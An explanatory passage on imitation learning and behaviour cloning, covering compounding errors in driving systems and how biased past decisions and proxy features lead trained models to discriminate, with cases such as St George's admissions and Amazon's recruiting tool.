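Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach the bound, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. On an ordinary road, however, a driver can usually steer back a car that has drifted ten centimetres. If an expert taking over after any single mistake can always limit the extra cost to u, the bound falls to uTε. With u = 20, which is one second of trouble in the example, it is 2.4 instead of 144. But this bound requires ε to be the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and recordings of the expert cannot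 supply examples of those.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A system first trains on a recording of an expert driving. The system then drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the original data, trains a new system on all of it and repeats the process. If a system drifts towards the edge of the road, the next version has examples of how to steer back.

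Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. One lap gave about 1,000 examples, and each method trained on up to 20 laps. When all the laps came from the person's own driving, adding laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

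A second test used the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A system trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and more examples of the same play did not improve it. A system trained with DAgger also had examples from those positions, and it learned to get free.

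In the third test, a program read handwritten words from left to right, using the letter it had just read as a clue to the next, so one error could lead to another. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training the program to use the previous letter as well, always giving it the correct one, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the program on its own earlier readings, including the wrong ones, and reached 85.5%. The gain was modest, probably because a misread letter affects only a small part of the next input, while a steering mistake changes the whole image.

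DAgger needs an expert to give the correct action in thousands of situations the expert did not choose. Rahmani and colleagues consider this expensive and hard to scale, especially for long tasks. One variant, HG-DAgger, has the expert take control only in states that seem risky. Public roads add another difficulty, because a poorly trained system has to drive before anyone can collect its mistakes.

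Qu and colleagues avoid that danger by staging the failures in a simulator. They let partly trained systems and scripted disturbances control the car until something goes wrong, and an expert labels every situation along the way with the action it would have taken. In their tests on CARLA, a driving simulator, the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. Their system used this record to predict the consequences of possible manoeuvres before choosing one. It completed 95% of the route distance on a standard set of CARLA routes, more than any method they compared it with. However, it received a bird's-eye view of the simulated traffic, which contains more information than a real car's cameras provide.

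### Does the error have to grow with the length of the drive?

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead studied how well a learner can do after training on a given number of complete demonstrations. They found that behaviour cloning with log loss can do much better than the T²ε bound suggests. If each decision can add a penalty of up to 1, the new bound on the extra penalty grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the total penalty for a drive has a fixed limit, the new bound does not grow with T.

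Suppose, for example, that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that a candidate rule would depart from the expert at some point in 1% of drives. The chance that 1,000 recorded drives contain none of these departures is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, however long each drive lasts. Whole demonstrations can therefore limit the chance of making any mistake during a drive, whereas ε measures mistakes per decision.

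The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly and that it applies the same rule at every moment. Experts who sometimes choose at random are harder to copy, and the error can then still grow with T². Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and in both the copy did no worse relative to the expert when the task was longer. They also proved that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert during training cannot improve on this form of cloning. They still expect such questioning to help in practice, because their assumptions leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult.

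One such difficulty is that a system may be unable to represent the person it copies. A driver glances in the mirrors and remembers a cyclist from a few seconds ago, while a network may receive only the current view ahead. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that a learner in this case could in principle still avoid the growth in error, but that efficient algorithms can achieve only part of that improvement.

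Steering is also continuous. The system will almost never match the driver exactly (it might turn the wheel by 3.01 degrees instead of 3.00), so counting every mismatch as an error would put ε close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of the errors. It proves that, for some tasks, the error in use exceeds the error on the recorded drives by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away without intervention.

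The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the controls. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the machines apart, and any rule that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, random control inputs, or none at all, gave larger errors than the learned rules at first but smaller ones in the end, because their errors did not build up.

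This result applies to learners whose output is a smooth function of the current situation, with at most simple random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that even plain cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which is roughly what Pomerleau's displaced images provided. Converting a continuous action into a choice from a list can also help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) finds that the rounding error grows only as a power of T if the machine is stable and the learned behaviour is smooth in a certain sense.

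Another method is *action chunking*, in which the system predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it uses a new image. Nearly all recent robot systems do this. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied it on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, not from the current one. A system that always acted on an older image did at least as well as one that used chunks. Human reaction time may be part of the reason, since a recorded action is a response to something the person saw a moment before. The study used robot arms, and driving may need faster reactions to other people.

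### Mostly straight roads

Most driving is uneventful, and so are most records of it. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving records, in which 73.9% of scenes show straight driving. A system that only drove straight would suit almost three quarters of these scenes. Straight driving therefore has the most influence on training.

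In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) found it harder than expected to balance turns and straight driving in the training data. Kieto's program collected 448 recordings, mostly about 30 seconds long, and selected them so that left turns, right turns and straight crossings were evenly represented. But training used windows of five frames, and 89% of these showed straight driving, because most of each recording covers the approach to a junction and the road beyond it. Left turns made up 5.9% of the windows and right turns 4.7%. By the end of training, the squared error was about 2.6 times as high on left turns as on straight stretches, and more than twice as high on right turns.

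The scarcity of turns in the data is one likely cause, but the experiment cannot separate it from others. Steering varies more in a turn, which leaves more room for error. The system also received a suggested path from the simulator's map, which always followed the first available branch at a junction, even if the recorded car took another. The recorded driver was also the simulator's autopilot, so the study gives no direct evidence about human driving.

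The system could still drive despite its higher error on turns. Kieto reports that the publicly released version, from earlier in the training, drove for hours without a collision on simulated roads with no other traffic. It also sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the data contained no deliberate recoveries. Each recording did start off course, by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, and the system may have learned something about getting back from the autopilot's corrections. Kieto observed these drives but did not keep systematic counts.

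### Drivers who break the rules

Behaviour cloning fits what drivers did, whether or not it was legal. Tesla said in 2023 that only about 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop at stop signs, and that it had trained its driving software specially to make full stops. With unadjusted data, a system that always gave the most common response would never stop completely, and one that reproduced the frequencies in the data would do so about once in 200 times. To make full stops count as much in total as rolling stops, engineers would have to give each full stop about 199 times the weight of a rolling stop. The training method cannot choose this weighting, because both kinds of example have the same type of label. Someone who knows what the law requires has to mark or select the examples that comply.

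Tesla recalled cars in 2022 because they could roll through stop signs. Its engineers had programmed that behaviour as a feature, so the recall provides no evidence about what a system learns from drivers.

Rule-breaking also occurs in research data. Lian and colleagues found examples in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving records. In one scene from Singapore, the human drives the wrong way down a lane. In another, from Las Vegas, the human turns left against a traffic light. A system that trains on these scenes receives both maneuvers as correct answers.

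One remedy, PaIR-Drive, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. One part of the system learns to reproduce the human path. Another part starts from that path and tries variations, such as moving to the left or slowing down. A simulator scores each variation on criteria that include safety, progress and comfort, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the car is in use, there is no human path, so the second part starts from the path that the first part proposes.

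To test whether this could correct bad driving, Lian and colleagues selected the NAVSIM scenes where the human path scored below 80 out of 100 and used the second part to adjust those paths. The average score rose from 50.0 to 60.8.

| Measure (100 is best) | Human path | Adjusted path |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Correct driving direction | 97.0 | 98.3 |
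| Keeping to the lane | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| Progress along the route | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Time to a possible collision | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Comfort compared with earlier motion | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Extended comfort | 56.6 | 49.3 |

Lane keeping improved the most. The traffic-light score also rose, but about three quarters of the shortfall remained. One comfort score fell by seven points, which fits how the benchmark calculates its total. The benchmark multiplies the scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction and traffic lights, so a zero on any of these makes the total zero. Each comfort measure has only a small weight in an average. Training on such a score therefore favours a legal path over an illegal one, even if the legal path is jerkier.

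These scenes were selected as the worst cases. Over the whole test set, the adjustment raised the human score only from 90.3 to 91.9. A low score may also come from sensible driving that the formula penalises, such as leaving the lane to pass a parked lorry. The comparison also favours the method, because it was trained on rewards that overlap with the measures in the final score, while the human drivers were just trying to reach their destinations.

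Without a human path to start from, the systems still scored below people. DiffusionDrive, which learns by imitation, scored 84.3 on the same test, and adding PaIR-Drive brought it to 87.9. Generating six candidates and keeping the best raised the score to 89.6, just under the human score of 90.3.

The imitation systems that Lian and colleagues compared on this test all scored at least 99.8 for obeying traffic lights. When a violation appears in only a few scenes, lawful examples far outnumber it, and a system that learns the general pattern will mostly obey. Rolling through stop signs is different because, according to Tesla's figures, it is what drivers usually do.

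Rahmani and colleagues report that Waymo researchers also combined imitation with rewards, using over 100,000 miles of real driving data, and that the rewards made the system considerably more robust in difficult situations. Such situations are rare in the records, so a reward can guide the system where it has few examples to copy.

### Speeding and overtaking in Belgium

In November 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives under constant human supervision, broke speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists illegally. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, compared the system to a bad human driver. If it learned these behaviors from people, it would be an example of a car copying its training data.

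The reports are based on *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, a study published in September by johanna.be, a Brussels road-safety group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. According to *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (Schock, 2026), the testers drove about 400 kilometres over three days in July, mostly on roads with low speed limits. The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, and it averaged 44 km/h in those sections. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases.

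The group also tested the car on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, and it repeatedly tried to overtake them. The supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times, and the car did not show the correct speed limit in any of the six cycle streets (Landymore, 2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*). Otherwise, the car generally treated pedestrians and cyclists with care and often gave way to them.

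These observations establish what the car did on those roads but not why, and the study contains evidence for another explanation of the speeding. In many of the 30 km/h zones, the car recognised the sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50 to the driver. Landymore puts the share of zones with a wrong limit on the display at 90%. One might expect an average of 44 km/h from a car keeping to a limit of 50 in city traffic. johanna.be suggests that the wrong limit contributed to the speeding, and Claims Journal put the problem in its headline, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

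The overtaking could have another cause. Passing a slow cyclist is legal on most roads, so a system could learn to do it from lawful drivers. If its training data contained few cycle streets, it would have had little chance to learn that passing is illegal there. That would be a gap in coverage, like a recogniser's lack of barred 7s, and removing every lawbreaking driver from the data would not fix it.

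The car could still have been imitating speeding drivers, even if the wrong limit also contributed. One check would be to look only at sections where the car displayed the correct 30 km/h. If it still drove at 44 there, the misread limit could not be the reason. A stronger test would be to train one version of the system on all the recorded driving and another without the speeding drivers, then compare them on the same streets. Only Tesla has the data and software to do that.

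## What happens when the examples are past decisions about people?

A label that records a decision about a person, such as whether a medical school interviewed an applicant, does not show whether the decision was fair. A system trained on such labels learns the standards people applied in practice, including any they would not have put in writing.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, helped read applications and decide whom to interview. He thought a computer could do this faster and more consistently. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, wrote a program to imitate them, and adjusted it until its results were close to theirs. In 1979 the computer and the human assessors both graded the applicants as a test, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. *A blot on the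 profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that by that year the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

About a quarter of applicants got past this stage to an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

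The program calculated a score from each application form. The form did not ask about race, so the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" by their surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being female.

Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls coming across the program by chance in November 1986. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection. High scores evidently counted against an applicant, and the 18-point difference equals the two penalties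 added together.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about 500 people a year, so 60 lost interviews would equal about one-eighth of the number it held.

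Others at the school had earlier chances to stop it. Before the school adopted the program, a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the discrimination internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. When staff questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

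Franglen's reply was probably correct about where the rules came from. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. But the school had also treated agreement with the panel as evidence that the program worked, and agreement cannot reveal a fault that the program shares with the panel. A fairer program can even score worse. Suppose the panel, out of prejudice, denied interviews to 60 applicants and interviewed 60 others in their place. A program that copied the panel except for its prejudice would produce a different decision for about 120 of the 2,000 applicants, or 6%. Anyone adjusting the program to maximise agreement would have a reason to put the prejudice back.

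The case predates modern machine learning, and Franglen set the penalties by hand, not with a learning algorithm. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, nevertheless calls the old admission files the program's training data. The term applies loosely, because Franglen compared the program's results with past decisions and changed its rules to reduce the difference, much as the checkers program changed its weights to reduce its error.

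Automating the decisions also made the discrimination easier to prove. Evans could quickly have the computer assess the same person as a white man and then as a black woman, whereas a panel could not assess someone afresh a second time. The commission could also read the penalties in the program. St George's was not obviously worse than schools without such a program. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

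Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, states that the commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission also recommended that the national application form include a question on racial origin. Leaving race off the form had made it hard to compare applicants with admitted students by race, and had not prevented discrimination.

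### Why hiding sex does not remove it

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that a biased label always biases predictions of the quality it stands for, while bias in another attribute may not. An obvious response is to keep the old decisions as labels but delete sex and race from the features, though whether this works depends on what other information the data contain.

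Suppose a past panel admitted 40% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, and equal numbers of each applied. A system trained with log loss scores each new applicant at the admission rate of similar past applicants. If the file records sex, men get 0.40 and women 0.20. If the file contains neither sex nor anything related to it, everyone gets 0.30, and the panel's bias has no effect on how applicants rank.

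Now suppose the file omits sex but lists a sports club. Every applicant belongs to one of two clubs of equal size. Men make up 90% of the rugby club, and women make up 90% of the netball club. The scores are then:

- rugby club: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.38
- netball club: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22

Club membership is a *proxy* for sex, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. The gap between the two scores is 0.16, which is 80% of the panel's original gap. The system can produce this gap without representing sex in any way, just by learning that the panel admitted more members of one club than of the other.

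Using the scores to fill a fixed number of places can make the result more unequal than the panel's decisions. If the school has room for 30% of applicants and takes those with the highest scores, every place goes to a member of the rugby club, so 90% of the new students are men. The panel also admitted 30% of applicants, but 67% of those it admitted were men. In real admissions records, grades and other features also separate applicants, which usually makes the effect smaller. A cut-off can still turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in admissions.

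A real file rarely contains one proxy this strong, but it may contain many weak ones that together identify sex or race well. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) therefore measured proxies by how well all the other features together could predict a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. They took seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways. To create label bias, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable for some members of the disadvantaged group. To create underrepresentation, they removed members of that group, in some runs all of them. They also strengthened or weakened the proxies, and they tested every system on undamaged data.

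Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more harmful. The example of the two clubs suggests why, since the harm there required both biased labels and a proxy. If the panel had treated men and women equally, the clubs would have had the same admission rate, and the proxy would have been harmless. Without a proxy in the file, the biased labels would have lowered everyone's score alike.

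More examples helped with barred 7s, but they would not help here, because further decisions by a biased panel only give the system a more precise estimate of how the panel treated women.

### An experiment with a known bias

Researchers can rarely tell how biased admissions records are, because nobody knows what scores a fair panel would have given. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* by adding a bias of known size to real scores.

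Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each file held a CV, transcripts, three letters of recommendation, short essays and structured information such as test scores. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, and most received between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these as the true scores. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged *b* points, which put men ahead by an extra 2*b* points on average. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5 and trained a new set of models on the altered scores each time.

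The models did not receive the applicant's sex as a feature. For each kind of document, they received a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These embeddings and some structured information came to about 1,000 numbers per applicant. Each model predicted the score as a weighted sum of these numbers and was fitted with a penalty on large weights.

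Isley and colleagues measured discrimination using the method of a *correspondence experiment*, which compares applications that differ only in the apparent sex or race of the applicant. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers job applications that differed only in the name, and applicants called Lakisha or Jamal got fewer replies than those called Emily or Greg. Collier had done much the same with a single applicant on Evans's screen. Isley and colleagues used language models to make a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles, family words such as "son", and memberships such as fraternities. They measured a model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for the male and female versions.

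The size of this bias follows from three steps.

1. A model that fits the altered scores as well as possible predicts the applicant's expected true score plus the expected alteration.
2. If the file suggests that the applicant is a man with probability *p*, the expected alteration is *bp* − *b*(1 − *p*), which equals *b*(2*p* − 1).
3. Changing a file from its female to its male version raised *p* by 0.91 on average, so it raised the expected alteration by 2*b* × 0.91.

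The result is

bias = baseline + 2*b* × 0.91,

where the baseline is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores. The formula assumes that the alteration depends on sex alone and on nothing else in the file. It also covers the two clubs, where the panel's rates were 0.10 above and below the average and moving from the netball to the rugby club raised the probability of being a man from 0.1 to 0.9. The gap is therefore 2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.16, as before.

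The baseline bias was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, so models trained on the original scores slightly favoured the female versions. With *b* = 1, the formula gives a bias of −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18 points in favour of the male version of the same application. The measured bias broadly followed the formula as *b* increased.

Isley and colleagues then admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As *b* rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell steeply, to almost zero at *b* = 2.5. The class's average true score fell too, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women. The decline began well before *b* reached 2.5, which is an extreme value because it moves the average man and woman five points further apart on a scale where most applicants are within seven points of each other.

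These results depend on how clearly the embeddings encode sex, which the researchers measured with *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a model, given the files of a random male applicant and a random female applicant, correctly picks which is the man's. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. With the embeddings of the original files, the AUC was 99.6%. An open-source embedding gave 98.2%, but changing the apparent sex of a file moved the estimated probability by only 0.67 instead of 0.91. The bias grew more slowly as a result, as the formula predicts.

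### Four ways to take sex out

*Redaction* removes the explicit signs of sex before the text reaches the model. Isley and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they", names with a placeholder, and the other words they had swapped in the audit with neutral ones. A model could still predict sex from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.3%, using subtler regularities in the text.

A redacted model always passes the correspondence test, because redaction makes the male and female versions of a file identical. It can still favour men through clues that the audit did not change and the redaction did not remove. Isley and colleagues found that such models can still reproduce the bias in the labels. The classes these models admitted were less balanced and had lower true scores than those chosen with the expert criteria described below.

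Redaction may still help a lot. Instead of asking a language model to compare CVs with a job description, employers can train a scoring model on their own past recruitment data. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested this approach in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, using 24,000 artificial CVs that each had a fair score and a score biased by sex. They trained models on the biased scores with nine embeddings, then checked how many of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores appeared in each model's top 100.

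They also tried *adversarial training*, in which one part of a network learns to predict sex from the network's internal representation of an applicant. The rest of the network learns to make that prediction harder while keeping the representation useful for scoring.

| Biographies | Training | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 90–98% | 35–47% |
| Original | Adversarial | 86–96% | 49–69% |
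| Redacted | Ordinary | 78–86% | 61–71% |
| Redacted | Adversarial | 84–92% | 63–75% |

With the original biographies and ordinary training, women made up only 19 to 25 of the models' top 100, depending on which of the nine embeddings was used, even though the researchers had chosen settings partly to reduce the difference between the sexes. Redaction helped more than adversarial training. Using both found more of the best applicants overall with almost every embedding, but did not consistently narrow the gap between men and women. Models could still predict sex from the redacted biographies with 75–80% accuracy across the embeddings, down from 97–99.5% with the originals. Real CVs contain a wider range of clues than these artificial ones, so redaction might work less well on them.

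*Orthogonalisation*, which is related to adversarial training, changes the embedding so that its numbers no longer correlate with sex. If it removed every trace of sex, the share of women admitted would have to equal their share of applicants, whatever the applicants' qualifications. This corrects a bias against women but can penalise them if the women who applied are better qualified on average than the men. In the admissions experiment, orthogonalised models admitted a class with lower true scores than the criteria did, and still showed a moderate bias in the correspondence test.

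*Marginalisation* keeps the same model but changes how people use it. The model scores both the male and the female version of each application, and the applicant receives a weighted average of the two scores. This also guarantees a bias of zero in the correspondence test. It generally did better than orthogonalisation and redaction, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the criteria did.

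The negative baseline explains this. Models trained on the original scores favoured the female versions, although the officers' scores showed no clear sign of bias. Among applicants with similar ratings on the criteria, men scored 0.17 points higher than women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used signs of being female as partial evidence of those qualifications. Marginalisation removed this evidence without replacing it, so qualified women lost their places.

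The fourth approach starts by specifying what the model should consider. With the programme's admissions staff, Isley and colleagues drew up 396 criteria, which they call a *rubric*. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, and the rest came from letters, essays and CVs. Language models rated every application on each criterion, and the scoring model received these ratings instead of the embeddings. The AUC for predicting sex fell to 61.7%. Bias in the correspondence test was close to zero at every level of *b*. Of all the methods, this one admitted the most balanced classes with the highest true scores.

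The comparison gives the criteria an advantage in recovering the officers' scores, however, because the researchers based the criteria on the guide that officers had used to give those scores, then revised them when a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers. A second test partly answers this objection, though it covered only people the programme had already admitted. The researchers took the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who had enrolled in 2024 and added a bias to them in the same way. Models using the criteria again selected students with better real grades than models using embeddings did, and the share of women they selected changed much less as the bias grew.

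### Why more information can make predictions worse

Isley and colleagues also gave a model both the embeddings and the criteria. It predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model given only the criteria, but it predicted the true scores less accurately, even though it had more information.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* how adding information to a model can worsen its predictions when a recorded label stands in for the true outcome. Their main example is a model that predicts future arrests to estimate future crime. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to arrest. That person is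 therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

They give a general formula for the effect of adding a feature on the squared error. It can be written as

change in error = V − 2C.

V is the average squared size of the movements by which the new feature separates the predictions for people who are alike on all the other features. C is the covariance between these movements and the true outcome. It is positive if the predictions tend to rise for people whose true outcome is higher. Because V squares the movements, every movement adds error, and the feature improves predictions only if the movements follow the true outcome closely enough to offset that error.

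In the example of the two clubs, adding club membership moves every score by 0.08, from 0.30 to either 0.38 or 0.22, so V is 0.08², or 0.0064. Men and women are equally qualified, so club membership has no relation to true quality and C is zero. The squared error in predicting quality therefore rises by 0.0064. Measured against the panel's decisions, C equals V, so the error falls by 0.0064. A developer who has only the panel's decisions will see the error fall but won't see that the predictions of quality have become less accurate.

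If the recorded label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, C equals V for the true outcome as well. More information then helps, or at least does no harm, so the usual advice to use everything available is sound. That advice can fail when the errors in the label are systematic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also found this failure in real medical data that used spending on care as a proxy for illness.

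Developers cannot tell from the theorem alone which features to leave out, because C depends on the true outcome, which they usually cannot observe. In a study of 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who would really reoffend. Whether including neighbourhood helped depended on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. Someone who knows how the records were made has to judge which assumption is plausible.

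Experts make that judgement in advance when they choose the criteria. If the criteria cover everything officers legitimately consider, the rest of the text adds no information about the true score, so C is close to zero for anything added from it. The added text can still help predict the bias because it contains traces of a person's sex. This would explain why the combined model did worse on the true scores.

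Criteria keep out information that officers consider irrelevant, but they cannot prevent biased labels from giving the wrong weight to relevant information. Isley and colleagues tested this by rewarding applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalising everyone else. The criteria included field of study, so the model learned the unjustified reward directly. It still passed the correspondence test and admitted a larger share of women than the embedding models did. But as the reward grew, the true scores of its admitted class fell, eventually below those of the classes the embedding models admitted.

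In that case, the near-zero result in the correspondence test was correct but incomplete. Changing a woman's name to a man's did not change her score because the model penalised her field of study, which stayed the same. The test can detect different treatment of the same application, but not unjustified weights on criteria that happen to disadvantage one group. It can also be hard to decide whether a weight is justified, since people disagree about how much a public policy programme should value an economics degree or leadership experience.

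When the researchers used random subsets of the features, the bias stayed near zero even with a tenth of them, but the quality of the admitted class was lower. A short list of neutral criteria can therefore be fair in the narrow sense of the test and still be poor at finding good students. Excluding group membership from the criteria also prevents its use where it might be justified, such as in assessing some medical risks.

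### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018) described an abandoned Amazon project in the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it who spoke anonymously. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Those CVs had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

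By 2015 Amazon had found that the system did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

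Amazon changed the programs to treat the specific terms it had found as neutral, but Dastin's sources said this did not rule out other discriminatory patterns. The redaction experiments support that caution, since even much more thorough editing left enough clues to predict sex fairly well. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

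Most accounts treat the case as an example of a machine copying sexist hiring decisions. That may be right, but Dastin does not specify what outcome the models learned to predict. He attributes the bias to most of the CVs coming from men, which alone does not explain a penalty for the word "women's". If a company hires 10% of its male applicants and 10% of its female applicants, the word does not predict rejection, even if men send nine CVs out of ten. With few women in the data, the model's estimates for them would be less precise, but not necessarily lower.

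Isley and colleagues propose another explanation, in which the hiring decisions were fair but the data omitted something relevant to the job. Suppose that half of the male applicants and a quarter of the female applicants had experience with a particular programming tool, which their CVs did not mention. The company learned about it at interview and hired 40% of the people with this experience, regardless of sex, and nobody else. It would have hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. In a model trained on the CVs, the word "women's" would lower an applicant's score. If the CVs contained no other useful information and clearly indicated sex, the model would score a woman with experience of the tool at 0.10 and a man with the same experience at 0.20, although the company would have given each of them a 40% chance.

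The experienced woman is disadvantaged under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If missing information caused the penalty, Amazon could have removed it by recording applicants' experience, because sex would then no longer have helped to predict who was hired. If prejudiced decisions caused it, a model with full records of experience could still have learned to rank men above equally experienced women, and further details about the applicants might have supplied more proxies for sex.

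The models gave little weight to programming skills and made nearly random recommendations. This suggests that they lacked much of the information they needed, which fits the second explanation, but prejudice could also have played a part. One way to separate the two causes would be to compare the past hiring rates of men and women with the same job-relevant qualifications, as Isley and colleagues did for admissions scores. That comparison requires a record of those qualifications, which the CVs may not have contained.

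## Is a recorded outcome safer to learn from than a recorded decision?

A developer who distrusts past decisions can train a system on what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient fell ill, a borrower repaid or a defendant committed another offence. Outcomes have a clear advantage over decisions because they can prove the decision-maker wrong. If a loan officer underrates applicants from one district, a file of approvals and refusals only records the officer's opinion, but the repayments of applicants who received loans may contradict it.

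Earlier decisions can still affect a record of outcomes. Institutions influence what gets measured, people act on the risks they see, and some outcomes never occur because a lender refused a loan or a judge kept a defendant in jail.

### Health costs in place of illness

Many American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Outsiders can rarely study such products, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

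The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its features included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically selected the top 3% of patients by score for the care programme. It also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

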